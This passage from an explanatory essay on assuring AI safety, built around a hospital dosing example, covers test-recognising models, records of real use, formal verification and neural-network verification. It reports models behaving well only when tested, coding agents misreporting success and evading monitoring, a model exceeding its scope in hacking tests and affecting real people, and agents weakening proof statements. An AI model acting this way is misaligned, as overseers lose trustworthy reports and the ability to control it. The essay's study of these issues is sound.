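A model that has learned to recognise tests in the ordinary way must rely on differences between tests and real use, which testers can try to remove. Tests can still be informative if some differences remain. Suppose a test-only model mistakes one test in ten for real use and gets one in ten of those doses badly wrong. It fails one test in 100 and has a 0.7% chance of passing 500. If ordinary models never fail, 500 passes lower the probability that the model is test-only from one in 100 to about one in 15,000.

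This works only if the model's mistakes about what is a test are independent of each other. If every test contains the same cue, such as the blank field for the nurse's name, the model could recognize all 500 as tests.

Researchers at OpenAI proposed building tests from real conversations by removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. Anthropic starts audits from real internal sessions only sparingly, partly because one model's session differs from what another model would have produced.

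Realistic tests can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes hacking tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests, which is safer but may make the tests easier to recognise.

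In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) suggests that developers could also keep details of their tests out of training data. A model would then know less about what tests look like, though it could still notice an implausible scenario. Cam says the case for doing this rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and calls for experiments.

The hospital has an easier task because it can run the model on live records while nurses still decide the doses. It sends each record to the model twice, once through the ward's system and once through the test system, and compares the two recommendations. A test-only model would recommend different doses for about one record in ten. If 100 records, half a day's worth, produced no differences, the probability of a test-only model would fall from 1% to less than one in 3 million.

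Rarer differences take longer to rule out. The hospital continues for five months and finds no differences in 30,000 records, so it can say with 95% confidence that the two recommendations differ for fewer than one record in 10,000. Specialists don't need to check the doses, because the hospital is only looking for differences. The test still doesn't fully match deployment, because the live records list past doses that nurses chose, whereas after deployment they will list the model's own.

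This method is less useful for an AI agent that runs programs or sends emails. If testers hold back its actions, the agent doesn't see their results, and its next steps may differ from those it would take in real use.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in six models, a simple classifier trained on this activity could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. In some models, researchers can also alter this signal, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports from experiments on open models. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress the signal, its original test results overstated its safety. If its behavior doesn't change, those results are more credible, provided that the suppression worked.

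A newer method translates a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct it from the description. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee that the descriptions are true, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

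Evidence of this kind can change the hospital's 1% figure. Suppose an inspection raises an alarm for 95% of test-only models and 5% of ordinary ones. If the inspection raises no alarm, the probability that the model is test-only falls to about 0.05%, which is low enough for the hospital. However, it is hard to check whether the 95% is right. Researchers can try the inspection on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, but a model that developed the same behaviour by accident may look different inside.

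### Records of real use

Records of real use avoid the problem of inferring behaviour from tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. If the sessions are independent, the sampling error on each figure is about 0.3 percentage points.

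Anthropic monitored Fable 5.1 inside the company and found it working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses). The 200-fold gap between this figure and the one in Zhang's study doesn't measure how much safer Fable is, because Zhang's study counted sessions, which can contain many completions, and the two teams looked for different behaviours. Anthropic's figure also covers some test transcripts as well as real work. Both figures leave out any misbehaviour that the monitoring missed.

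The larger drawback is that records of real use don't exist until someone has relied on the system. They can justify continuing to use a coding agent or giving it slightly more important work, but not the first use of a system whose first serious failure would be a catastrophe.

### The comparison with people

Abdelnabi and Salem compare evaluation awareness to the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to change their behaviour when they know researchers are observing them. Most learner drivers keep to the speed limit during their test, and governments license them even though some will speed later.

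The comparison holds for ability. A learner who parks well during the test can park, and a model that calculates thousands of doses correctly can calculate doses, unless it found the answers somewhere. The comparison is weaker for what the driver or the model will do afterwards. For that, governments rely on accident records for millions of drivers, the power to fine people who speed, and the knowledge that drivers don't want to die in a crash, rather than on the driving test.

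We have much less evidence of that kind about a new AI model. Even its predecessor's behavior may be a poor guide to how it will behave, if peralice is right that a cue that barely affected Fable 5.1 strongly affects Fable 5.2. All copies of a model also share its faults, whereas a careless nurse endangers only one ward.

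## Proving that software meets a specification

A proof that covers every input cannot miss a rare failure, and it does not depend on how a system behaves during tests. The hospital has no such proof for the dosing model's judgement, but it can get one for the ceiling program.

### Writing the specification

The ceiling program receives a recommendation $r$ and sends a dose $d$ to the pump. Suppose that both are whole numbers of tenths of a unit, so the ceiling of 10 units is 100 (the hospital's numbers are again illustrative). Tony Hoare introduced the usual way of stating what such a program must do in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969):

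$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

This means that if the precondition $P$ is true before the program $C$ runs, the postcondition $Q$ is true when it finishes.

The hospital's first attempt has no precondition and the postcondition $d \le 100$, which is too weak. A program that always sends 0 satisfies it but would leave every patient without insulin. A program that sends −30 also satisfies it, and if the pump stores doses as unsigned 16-bit numbers, it will read −30 as 65,506, or about 6,551 units. A better postcondition requires that $d$ is always between 0 and 100, and that $d$ equals $r$ whenever $r$ is in that range.

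The hospital could deal with negative recommendations by adding the precondition $r \ge 0$, but then some other part of the system would have to make sure that $r$ is never negative. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs of this conditional kind for cryptography used in Windows and Azure. They cover every input that meets the stated preconditions. Nobody can promise that a neural network will never output a negative number, so the hospital's program handles that case itself:

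```
if r < 0 then d := 0
else if r > 100 then d := 100
else d := r
```

### Building the proof

The next step is to describe mathematically what each instruction does. Hoare's rule for an assignment such as $d := r$ works backwards. For a statement about $d$ to be true afterwards, the same statement with $r$ in place of $d$ has to be true beforehand. Applying the rule to each line for the requirement $0 \le d \le 100$ leaves three things to prove:

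- If $r < 0$, then $0 \le 0 \le 100$.
- If $r > 100$, then $0 \le 100 \le 100$.
- If $r$ is neither below 0 nor above 100, then $0 \le r \le 100$.

All three are true. The other requirement, that $d$ equals $r$ whenever $r$ is between 0 and 100, follows because only the last line runs in that case. If the programmer had forgotten the first line, the proof would have failed at the step showing that $r$ is at least 0, which would have revealed the missing case. Engineers often find faults this way before they complete a proof.

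Loops take more work. Suppose the pump delivers insulin in pulses of a tenth of a unit:

```
given := 0
while given < d:
    deliver one pulse
    given := given + 1
```

To prove that the patient gets exactly $d$ pulses, the engineer needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Here the invariant is that the pump has delivered `given` pulses and that `given` is at most $d$. Both parts are true at the start, when `given` is 0. The loop runs again only if `given` is less than $d$, and since both are whole numbers, adding 1 cannot take `given` past $d$. When the loop stops, `given` is at least $d$ and also at most $d$, so it equals $d$. The loop must stop because the gap between `given` and $d$ shrinks by one on each pass.

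Solvers can now do much of the routine logic. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that users often still have to supply the invariants, and that most software developers have never learned how. This is a major reason proofs have been expensive. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

The mathematical description also has to match the machine's arithmetic. Suppose a programmer measures doses in units and adds 0.1 for each pulse. In exact arithmetic, ten pulses make 1 unit and the loop stops. But computers cannot store 0.1 exactly in their usual 64-bit format, and adding it ten times gives 0.9999999999999999. That is less than 1, so the pump delivers an eleventh pulse, an overdose of 10%. A valid proof that assumed exact arithmetic would not rule out this overdose.

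### Checking it

Engineers then give the proof to a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq (formerly called Coq). The checker's reliability depends on its kernel, a small program that compares every step with a fixed list of logical rules. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes language models ideal for writing proofs, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the models can try again.

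The kernel itself can contain faults, as Lean's did when it accepted false "proofs". One defence is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people, because if they disagree, at least one has a fault. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists four such kernels, written in three programming languages.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof shows that the ceiling program never sends a number above 100. Several other things must also be true for this to mean that no patient gets a dangerous amount of insulin.

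| Assumption | How it could be false | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units is a safe limit | The patient is a toddler | Have a specialist set limits by weight |
| The pump counts in tenths of a unit | It counts in whole units and delivers 100 | Measure what comes out |
| Each pulse contains a tenth of a unit | A nurse loads insulin five times as concentrated | Make the pump scan the cartridge |
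| Each prescription produces one dose | A network fault sends the request twice | Limit the total over several hours |
| The compiled program matches the source code | The compiler has a fault | Prove the compiled program instead |
| The hardware follows its manual | A memory cell fails | Run the program on two processors |

The duplicated request is easy to overlook because it does not violate the specification. The program requests 10 units twice and the patient gets 20, but each dose is within the limit.

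Better proofs can remove some of these assumptions, though no proof about software can remove the one about the cartridge. A compiler translates the source code that people write into instructions for a processor, and a fault in it can break a program that was correct as written. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (October 2026) described a proof about a complete compiled program for x86, the most common type of processor in PCs and servers. Such a proof does not depend on the compiler, and the method works for any programming language. Keles (2026) welcomes this in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* but considers the remaining trusted base "still huge", because it includes descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

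### Whether unread proofs deserve belief

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program proofs would never give people much reason for confidence. Mathematicians believe a theorem, they said, because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result in their own work, which usually exposes any mistakes. They said nobody does this for a program proof, which is long, dull and useless for anything else. In their example, a programmer feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "verified".

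The main reply is that if a machine has checked every step of a proof, people need to trust the kernel rather than read the proof, and the kernel is widely used and short enough to read. Errors also get through the social process. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, and 11 years passed before Percy Heawood found the error. When Georges Gonthier finished a proof of the same theorem in Coq in 2005, nobody had to check its thousands of cases by hand.

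De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also argued that showing a program agrees with its specification is worth something only if people developed the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, engineers revise either the program or the specification in light of the other. A kernel does not solve this problem. If the hospital's programmer believes that the pump counts in whole units, the same mistake will appear in both the program and the specification, and the proof will still succeed.

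Keles argues that people trusted the early verified systems because researchers assumed the theorems about them were worth proving. They assumed this because the people who proved the theorems had reputations to protect, reviewers had examined the work, and others had built on it. These are much the same social processes that De Millo and colleagues described, applied to the specification instead of the proof. De Millo and colleagues therefore seem to have been right that trust depends on people examining the work, but wrong that people must read the proof itself; they need to examine the specification.

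### Whether a proof can apply to a physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm with certainty because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process in a machine. What people know about that machine comes from observation, so it is never certain. At most, a proof shows what will happen if the machine behaves as described.

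Ten researchers wrote to the journal, *Communications of the ACM*, to call the article ill-informed and to blame the editors for publishing it. The logician Jon Barwise replied more calmly in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that all applied mathematics has this gap. An engineer can prove that a bridge will bear a load, assuming the steel has a certain strength, and nobody thinks the calculation is worthless because steel can contain flaws.

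Fetzer's conclusion is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer testing, because a measured failure rate also can't establish with certainty how a machine will behave in the future. Processors behave as their manuals describe far more dependably than programmers write correct code, so a proof that leaves only the processor in doubt removes most of the risk of a programming error.

### The VIPER case

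The difference between a chip and a description of it led to a lawsuit over a microprocessor called VIPER. Researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed it in the 1980s for uses where failure could kill people. They described it at several levels of detail, from what each instruction should do down to the individual logic gates, and planned to show that each level matched the one above. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University used a proof checker to prove the first of these matches and part of the second. The laboratory relied on other methods, including simulation, to connect the design to the gates.

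Charter Technologies, a small company that had licensed VIPER, sold it as a chip whose design had been proved correct. Cohn had warned against interpreting the work this way, because a proof can cover a description of a device but not the device itself or its designers' intentions. Reviewers working for NASA also concluded that the proof was far from complete. Sales were poor, and in 1991 Charter sued the Ministry of Defence, arguing that the ministry had misrepresented what the laboratory had proved. Charter went into liquidation before the case reached trial, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof.

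The dispute was over what the word "proof" implied about the VIPER chip, so nobody had to show that a chip had failed. Keles wants engineers to stop talking about "formally verified software" because that phrase also leaves unclear what was proved. He wants them to say which properties of which program they have proved. A vendor that told the hospital its dosing system was "verified" might mean only that the software converts units correctly.

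### The record of verified software

Verified programs have faults, but far fewer than ordinary ones, and mostly in places the proofs did not cover. The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (the core of an operating system, which keeps other programs apart). *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes it as about 8,700 lines of C with a machine-checked proof that it does exactly what its specification says. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

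Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that proving the kernel's C code correct uncovered 160 faults. Testing, early use and automatic code analysis had found only 16 of them. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of low-level code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program.

Compilers allow a direct comparison of verified and unverified software. Xuejun Yang and colleagues spent three years generating random C programs and comparing the results from different compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), they reported more than 325 previously unknown faults. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code, including the verified compiler CompCert, but CompCert's wrong-code faults were in parts that its proof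 did not cover.

Some of the bugs found in the CompCert compiler were in its unverified front end, which translated C into the language where the proof began. Two more arose because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor omitted a 16-bit limit on numbers in instructions. CompCert produced instructions that exceeded the limit, and the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected them. CompCert's developers then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. After that, testing that used about six years of processor time found no case where the version under development produced wrong code, and CompCert was the only compiler in the study with that result.

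In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 faults in three verified distributed systems, programs that keep data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some of the faults crashed servers or gave users wrong answers. The team found no faults in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

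Both studies could have missed faults, so neither shows that the verified parts were perfect. But the researchers searched the verified and unverified parts of the same systems, and nearly all the faults they found were outside the verified parts or where those parts met the outside world. Once the hospital has verified the ceiling program, its engineers should therefore spend most of their testing time on the program's connections to the model and the pump.

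### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, few organisations could devote 20 person-years to verifying 8,700 lines of code. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the new interest in verification mainly to AI. AI agents write programs that nobody fully understands, so people need another way to check them. The agents also make proofs easier to write.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes the largest effort so far. With Theorem, a verification company, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove that programs cannot crash. The programs came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source libraries, meaning it runs them on vast numbers of partly random inputs. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of a library. Claude produced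 proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact claim. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code). There are about as many such inputs as a number with more than 150 million digits can express, so testing could cover only a negligible share. The claim applies under these conditions:

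- The program is compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design.
- It runs as a single thread, and the compiled file includes all the code it needs.
- Linux and the processor behave as a mathematical description of them says, and the program has a fixed amount of memory.

Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

Most of the libraries' users run versions compiled from the same source code for x86 or ARM rather than RISC-V, and the proofs do not strictly apply to those versions. The proofs are still good evidence about them, because a mistake in the source code would usually show up on every processor. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) points out that the proofs also do not cover faults involving several threads, code loaded while a program runs, or hardware faults.

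OpenNET reports that the attempt to prove these libraries safe uncovered hundreds of faults that earlier random testing, or fuzzing, had missed. One fault, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs write past the end of a block of memory, which attackers can often exploit. Fuzzing can miss a fault that few inputs trigger. If a crash requires four particular bytes in one place, for example, purely random bytes will trigger it about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Fuzzers improve on those odds by keeping inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they can still miss a rare combination, whereas a proof cannot be completed without accounting for it.

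All this took a few weeks. OpenNET puts the result at about 180 million lines of proof, while Keles puts it at a billion. Even at the lower figure, someone reading a line a second for eight hours every working day would need 25 years to finish. At the seL4 team's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, writing it would have taken 18,000 person-years. That comparison overstates the AI's achievement, because machine-written proofs about individual processor instructions are much wordier than human ones. A typical program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines. The seL4 team also proved far more than the absence of crashes.

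In November, Google DeepMind went beyond proving that software won't crash. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that verified the core cryptographic protections in Signal, a private messaging app, down to the machine instructions. The paper puts the proof at over three million lines of Lean. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives about 6.5 million, and adds that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, which is only part of Signal's library.

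*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Human experts decided what to prove, and only about 1% of the code needed human review. DeepMind also put two old faults back into a copy of the code, and the system proved the copy unsafe both times. This is a useful check on the specification, because one that was too weak would have allowed the faults. But two faults are very few, and a specification that ruled out only a quarter of such faults would still catch both about 6% of the time.

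### Whether specifications are now the bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and describing the program accurately. Their company sells this expertise, but they have evidence for the claim. When researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a database, keeps its copies consistent, it essentially returned the textbook version of the method from a published paper. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code.

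Models also change the claims they are supposed to prove. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. If $3^x = 5$, then

$$3^{x+2} = 3^2 \times 3^x = 9 \times 5 = 45$$

The researchers gave an AI system the false claim that the answer is 51. The system wrote the claim in Lean but made $x$ a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51. In another study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Of its translations, 89.5% compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If all the faithful translations compiled, nearly a third of those that compiled had the wrong meaning.

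An agent rewarded only for finished proofs has a reason to weaken the statement instead of reporting a fault. A kernel cannot detect this, because the weaker statement is true. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described the same problem, but the program, the specification and the proof may now all come from the same model within an hour.

How hard it is to write a specification depends on the property. "The program never crashes" means the same thing for every library, so Anthropic could turn existing tests into specifications automatically, which helps to explain how it covered 123 libraries in weeks. But a program that never crashes can still give a wrong answer, such as ten times the right dose of a drug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, and which automatic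 tools rarely detect.

Published standards provide good specifications for some tasks. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the standard for its compression format. But even a natural specification can omit an important requirement. One of Lean's examples is a theorem that compressing data with a version of zlib and then decompressing it returns the original. This would also be true if both programs left the data unchanged, so the theorem by itself doesn't prove that any compression happens.

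Testing can check a specification that a proof takes as given. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it follows a mathematical description of the language. To check the description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs and differed for about 850. OpenNET reports that the differences were known edge cases.

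Proofs therefore now take little effort for many properties of ordinary programs, though not yet for everything. Anthropic published some entry-point specifications that Claude could not prove, and programs with several threads are harder to verify. The claim about specifications seems right wherever people want more than the absence of crashes. AI can draft a specification and look for gaps in it, but someone who knows what the software is for still has to decide whether it describes the right behavior. That is easy for a maximum dose, but nobody knows how to write a specification for "the right dose for this patient".

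The hospital asks an AI system to prove that the compiled code of the ceiling program and the pump's loop meets a one-page specification, which a diabetes specialist, a nurse and an engineer review. To test the specification, the engineer makes 20 deliberately broken versions of the software and asks the AI system to prove that each one meets it. The AI system fails for 19 but succeeds for one that answers every request twice. The reviewers add a limit of 20 units in any four hours to the specification, the programmer makes the software keep a record of past doses, and the AI system completes a proof for the new version within the day. The model can still recommend 9 units for a patient who needs 3, and the ceiling program will pass that dose on to the pump.

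## Proving properties of neural networks

The proof about the ceiling program went through the code line by line, which worked because a programmer had written each line for a reason. A trained network instead consists of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. Training sets the weights automatically, and no single weight stands for a rule such as "give less insulin if the kidneys are failing". A verifier can read every weight, but nobody can give it a description of what each part of the network is for, in the way that a programmer can describe a loop with a loop invariant.

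Specifying what to prove is also hard. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) ask what the specification would be for the part of a driverless car that tells people from other objects. Nobody has defined "a person" in terms of pixels. Researchers therefore mostly prove local robustness, which means that every input within a small distance of a given one gets the same answer, though that answer may be wrong.

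### Bounding a network's output by hand

Suppose a tiny network recommends a dose $d$ from a blood-sugar reading $g$, in millimoles per litre. It has two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$ (the hospital's numbers are again illustrative):

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, g-5) \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, g-7) \qquad d = 2h_1 - h_2$$

Neural networks very often use the function $\max(0, x)$, called a ReLU. Suppose a patient's reading is 9, but the sensor can be off by up to 1 in either direction, so the true value is between 8 and 10. The hospital wants a proof that the dose is at most 10 units for every value in that range.

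Interval bound propagation works out the lowest and highest value that each unit can take, one layer at a time. Here $h_1$ is between 3 and 5, and $h_2$ is between 1 and 3. The dose is highest when $h_1$ is high and $h_2$ is low, so

$$2 \times 3 - 3 = 3 \;\le\; d \;\le\; 2 \times 5 - 1 = 9$$

That proves the claim. The bound is sound, meaning that the true dose can never fall outside it. But it is wider than necessary, because it combines $h_1 = 5$, which occurs only when the blood sugar is 10, with $h_2 = 1$, which occurs only when it is 8. In this range the dose is $2(g-5)-(g-7)$, or $g-3$, which is between 5 and 7. If the hospital had wanted a proof that the dose never exceeds 8, the method would have failed even though that claim is true.

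The excess grows with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the example of a layer that turns two numbers into their sum and their difference. If both numbers are between −1 and 1, the sum and difference are each between −2 and 2. A second layer of the same kind adds these together and gets twice the first number, which is between −2 and 2. Interval propagation treats the sum and difference as unrelated and gives −4 to 4, which is twice as wide as the true range. Each further pair of layers doubles that factor, so after 20 layers the interval is 1,024 times too wide. In one of the paper's experiments, using interval bounds for part of the calculation loosened the lower bound by about 6 in a four-layer network and by about 800 in a six-layer one.

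A method called CROWN avoids much of this by expressing each bound as a linear function of the original input. For readings from 8 to 10, it gives the dose as exactly $g-3$. CROWN has to approximate when a range includes the point where a ReLU bends. For readings from 6 to 10, $h_2$ is zero up to 7 and then rises, so CROWN encloses it between straight lines. The lower line can be 0, $g-7$ or any line in between. Choosing 0 gives a maximum dose of 10, while choosing $g-7$ gives 7, which is the true maximum. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best lower line at every unit.

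### Complete methods and the aircraft networks

All these methods are incomplete, meaning that they sometimes fail to prove a true claim. A complete method always reaches the right answer if it has enough time, usually by splitting the problem. If the hospital splits the range from 8 to 10 at 9, interval propagation gives doses of 4 to 7 for the lower half and 5 to 8 for the upper half, which together prove that the dose never exceeds 8. A verifier can also split on whether a ReLU is at zero or above it. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function and easy to check, but $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ combinations of states.

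Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed how to turn any problem of a standard type in logic into a question about a network. A method that could verify every network quickly would therefore solve all those logic problems quickly too, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The result concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between verifiers that includes 100 such logic problems, with up to 100 variables each, written as networks. Four verifiers solved all 100.

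Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Engineers had trained the networks to replace a table of recommendations that took up too much memory. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: turn weakly left, weakly right, strongly left or strongly right, or do nothing because there is no conflict. The ReLUs have about $10^{90}$ combinations of states, but the verifier split a ReLU only when it could not settle the question otherwise.

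One of the properties is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network does not report that there is no conflict. This is much closer than local robustness to what a pilot cares about, and it covers a range of situations rather than only those close to a single one. People could write it down because the networks have only five inputs, each a physical quantity.

The ten original properties, some of them checked on all 45 networks, give 186 cases to check. In the original work, the checks that finished took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools resolved all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. For each failure, the tools produced an input on which the network violates the property, which engineers can use to find out what went wrong.

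### What verifiers can do now

The 2026 competition had 3,373 questions in its main track, about networks ranging from about 100 parameters (mostly weights) to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. According to Ladner and colleagues, the runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108, and its developers created it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. The table gives the winner's results on some of the sets.

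| Networks | Parameters | Claim to check | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is suitable across a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Label stays the same if some or all pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
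| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label stays the same if every pixel changes slightly | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The people who proposed the questions removed easy ones from several sets and chose others so that the tools could finish in the time allowed. The 94% is therefore not the share of useful properties that a verifier could settle for a typical network.

A proof of robustness also does not show that a network is accurate. The two vision transformers label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. One classifier in the competition, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, labelled 57% of images correctly, and a verifier could prove that the correct label was stable for only 35%.

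Verifiers are also programs, and they have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 claims about the vision transformers, while no other tool proved more than 123. Hardly any false claims were left in that set, so it could not show whether ACT was wrong. The organisers want tools to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel checks proofs about software.

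Language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, as Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. A model with 300 billion would be more than 2,000 times the size of VGG-16. But size is only part of the problem. The winner had more trouble with the vision transformers than with VGG-16, which is about 1,800 times larger, although the transformers' set excluded the easiest claims. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines enclose such products less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG-16, but Ladner and Althoff (2026) had to verify claims about it one layer at a time in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* because verifiers could not yet handle the whole model.

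### Certificates that are themselves probabilistic

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of size, because it only requires running the network many times. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Instead of classifying an input once, the user adds random noise to many copies of it, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common answer has probability at least $p_A$, and every other answer has probability at most $p_B$. Then the most common answer stays the same for every input within a distance

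$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose the hospital only wants to know whether the dosing model recommends more than 5 units. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 millimoles per litre to the blood-sugar reading, and 99% of the noisy copies get "more than 5". Then $p_A$ is 0.99, $p_B$ is 0.01, and

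$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16$$

so the majority answer is the same for any reading within 1.16 of the original. In the worst case, all the noisy readings that get the other answer lie on the same side. If the original reading then moves 1 towards that side, or two standard deviations, "more than 5" still wins about 63% of the votes. At 1.16 the vote is tied. Near the reading where the model switches to a lower dose, the votes split evenly and $R$ shrinks to zero, which fits Hornischer's result that no useful model can be robust everywhere.

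The formula is a theorem, but the hospital has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the hospital can say with 99.9% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.6. With 100,000 copies the radius rises only to 1.9. At that confidence level, each certificate has up to a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. As with the Miller–Rabin test for primes, the tester supplies the randomness, so the certificate doesn't depend on which patients arrive. The certificate applies only to the majority vote, so a hospital that ran the model once per patient, without noise, would have no guarantee.

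Researchers cannot add normally distributed noise to a sentence, so they use other kinds of certificate for language models. The certificates in *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) guarantee a model's performance on altered versions of a prompt, but allow a stated share of failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Sampling gives an upper bound. If 10,000 sampled answers are all harmless, the probability of a harmful one is below about one in 1,900, with 99.5% confidence.

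Their main contribution is a lower bound on the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer, and it needs no confidence level. A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose the first token of an answer has probability 0.02, the second has probability 0.01, and those two tokens are enough to make the answer harmful. The probability of a harmful answer is then at least 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. The algorithm looks for such openings and adds up their probabilities. It can prove that a model is too dangerous to use, but it cannot prove that a model is safe, because the search may have missed some harmful answers. It also relies on another model or a person to judge which answers are harmful.

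### Proofs from a model's internals

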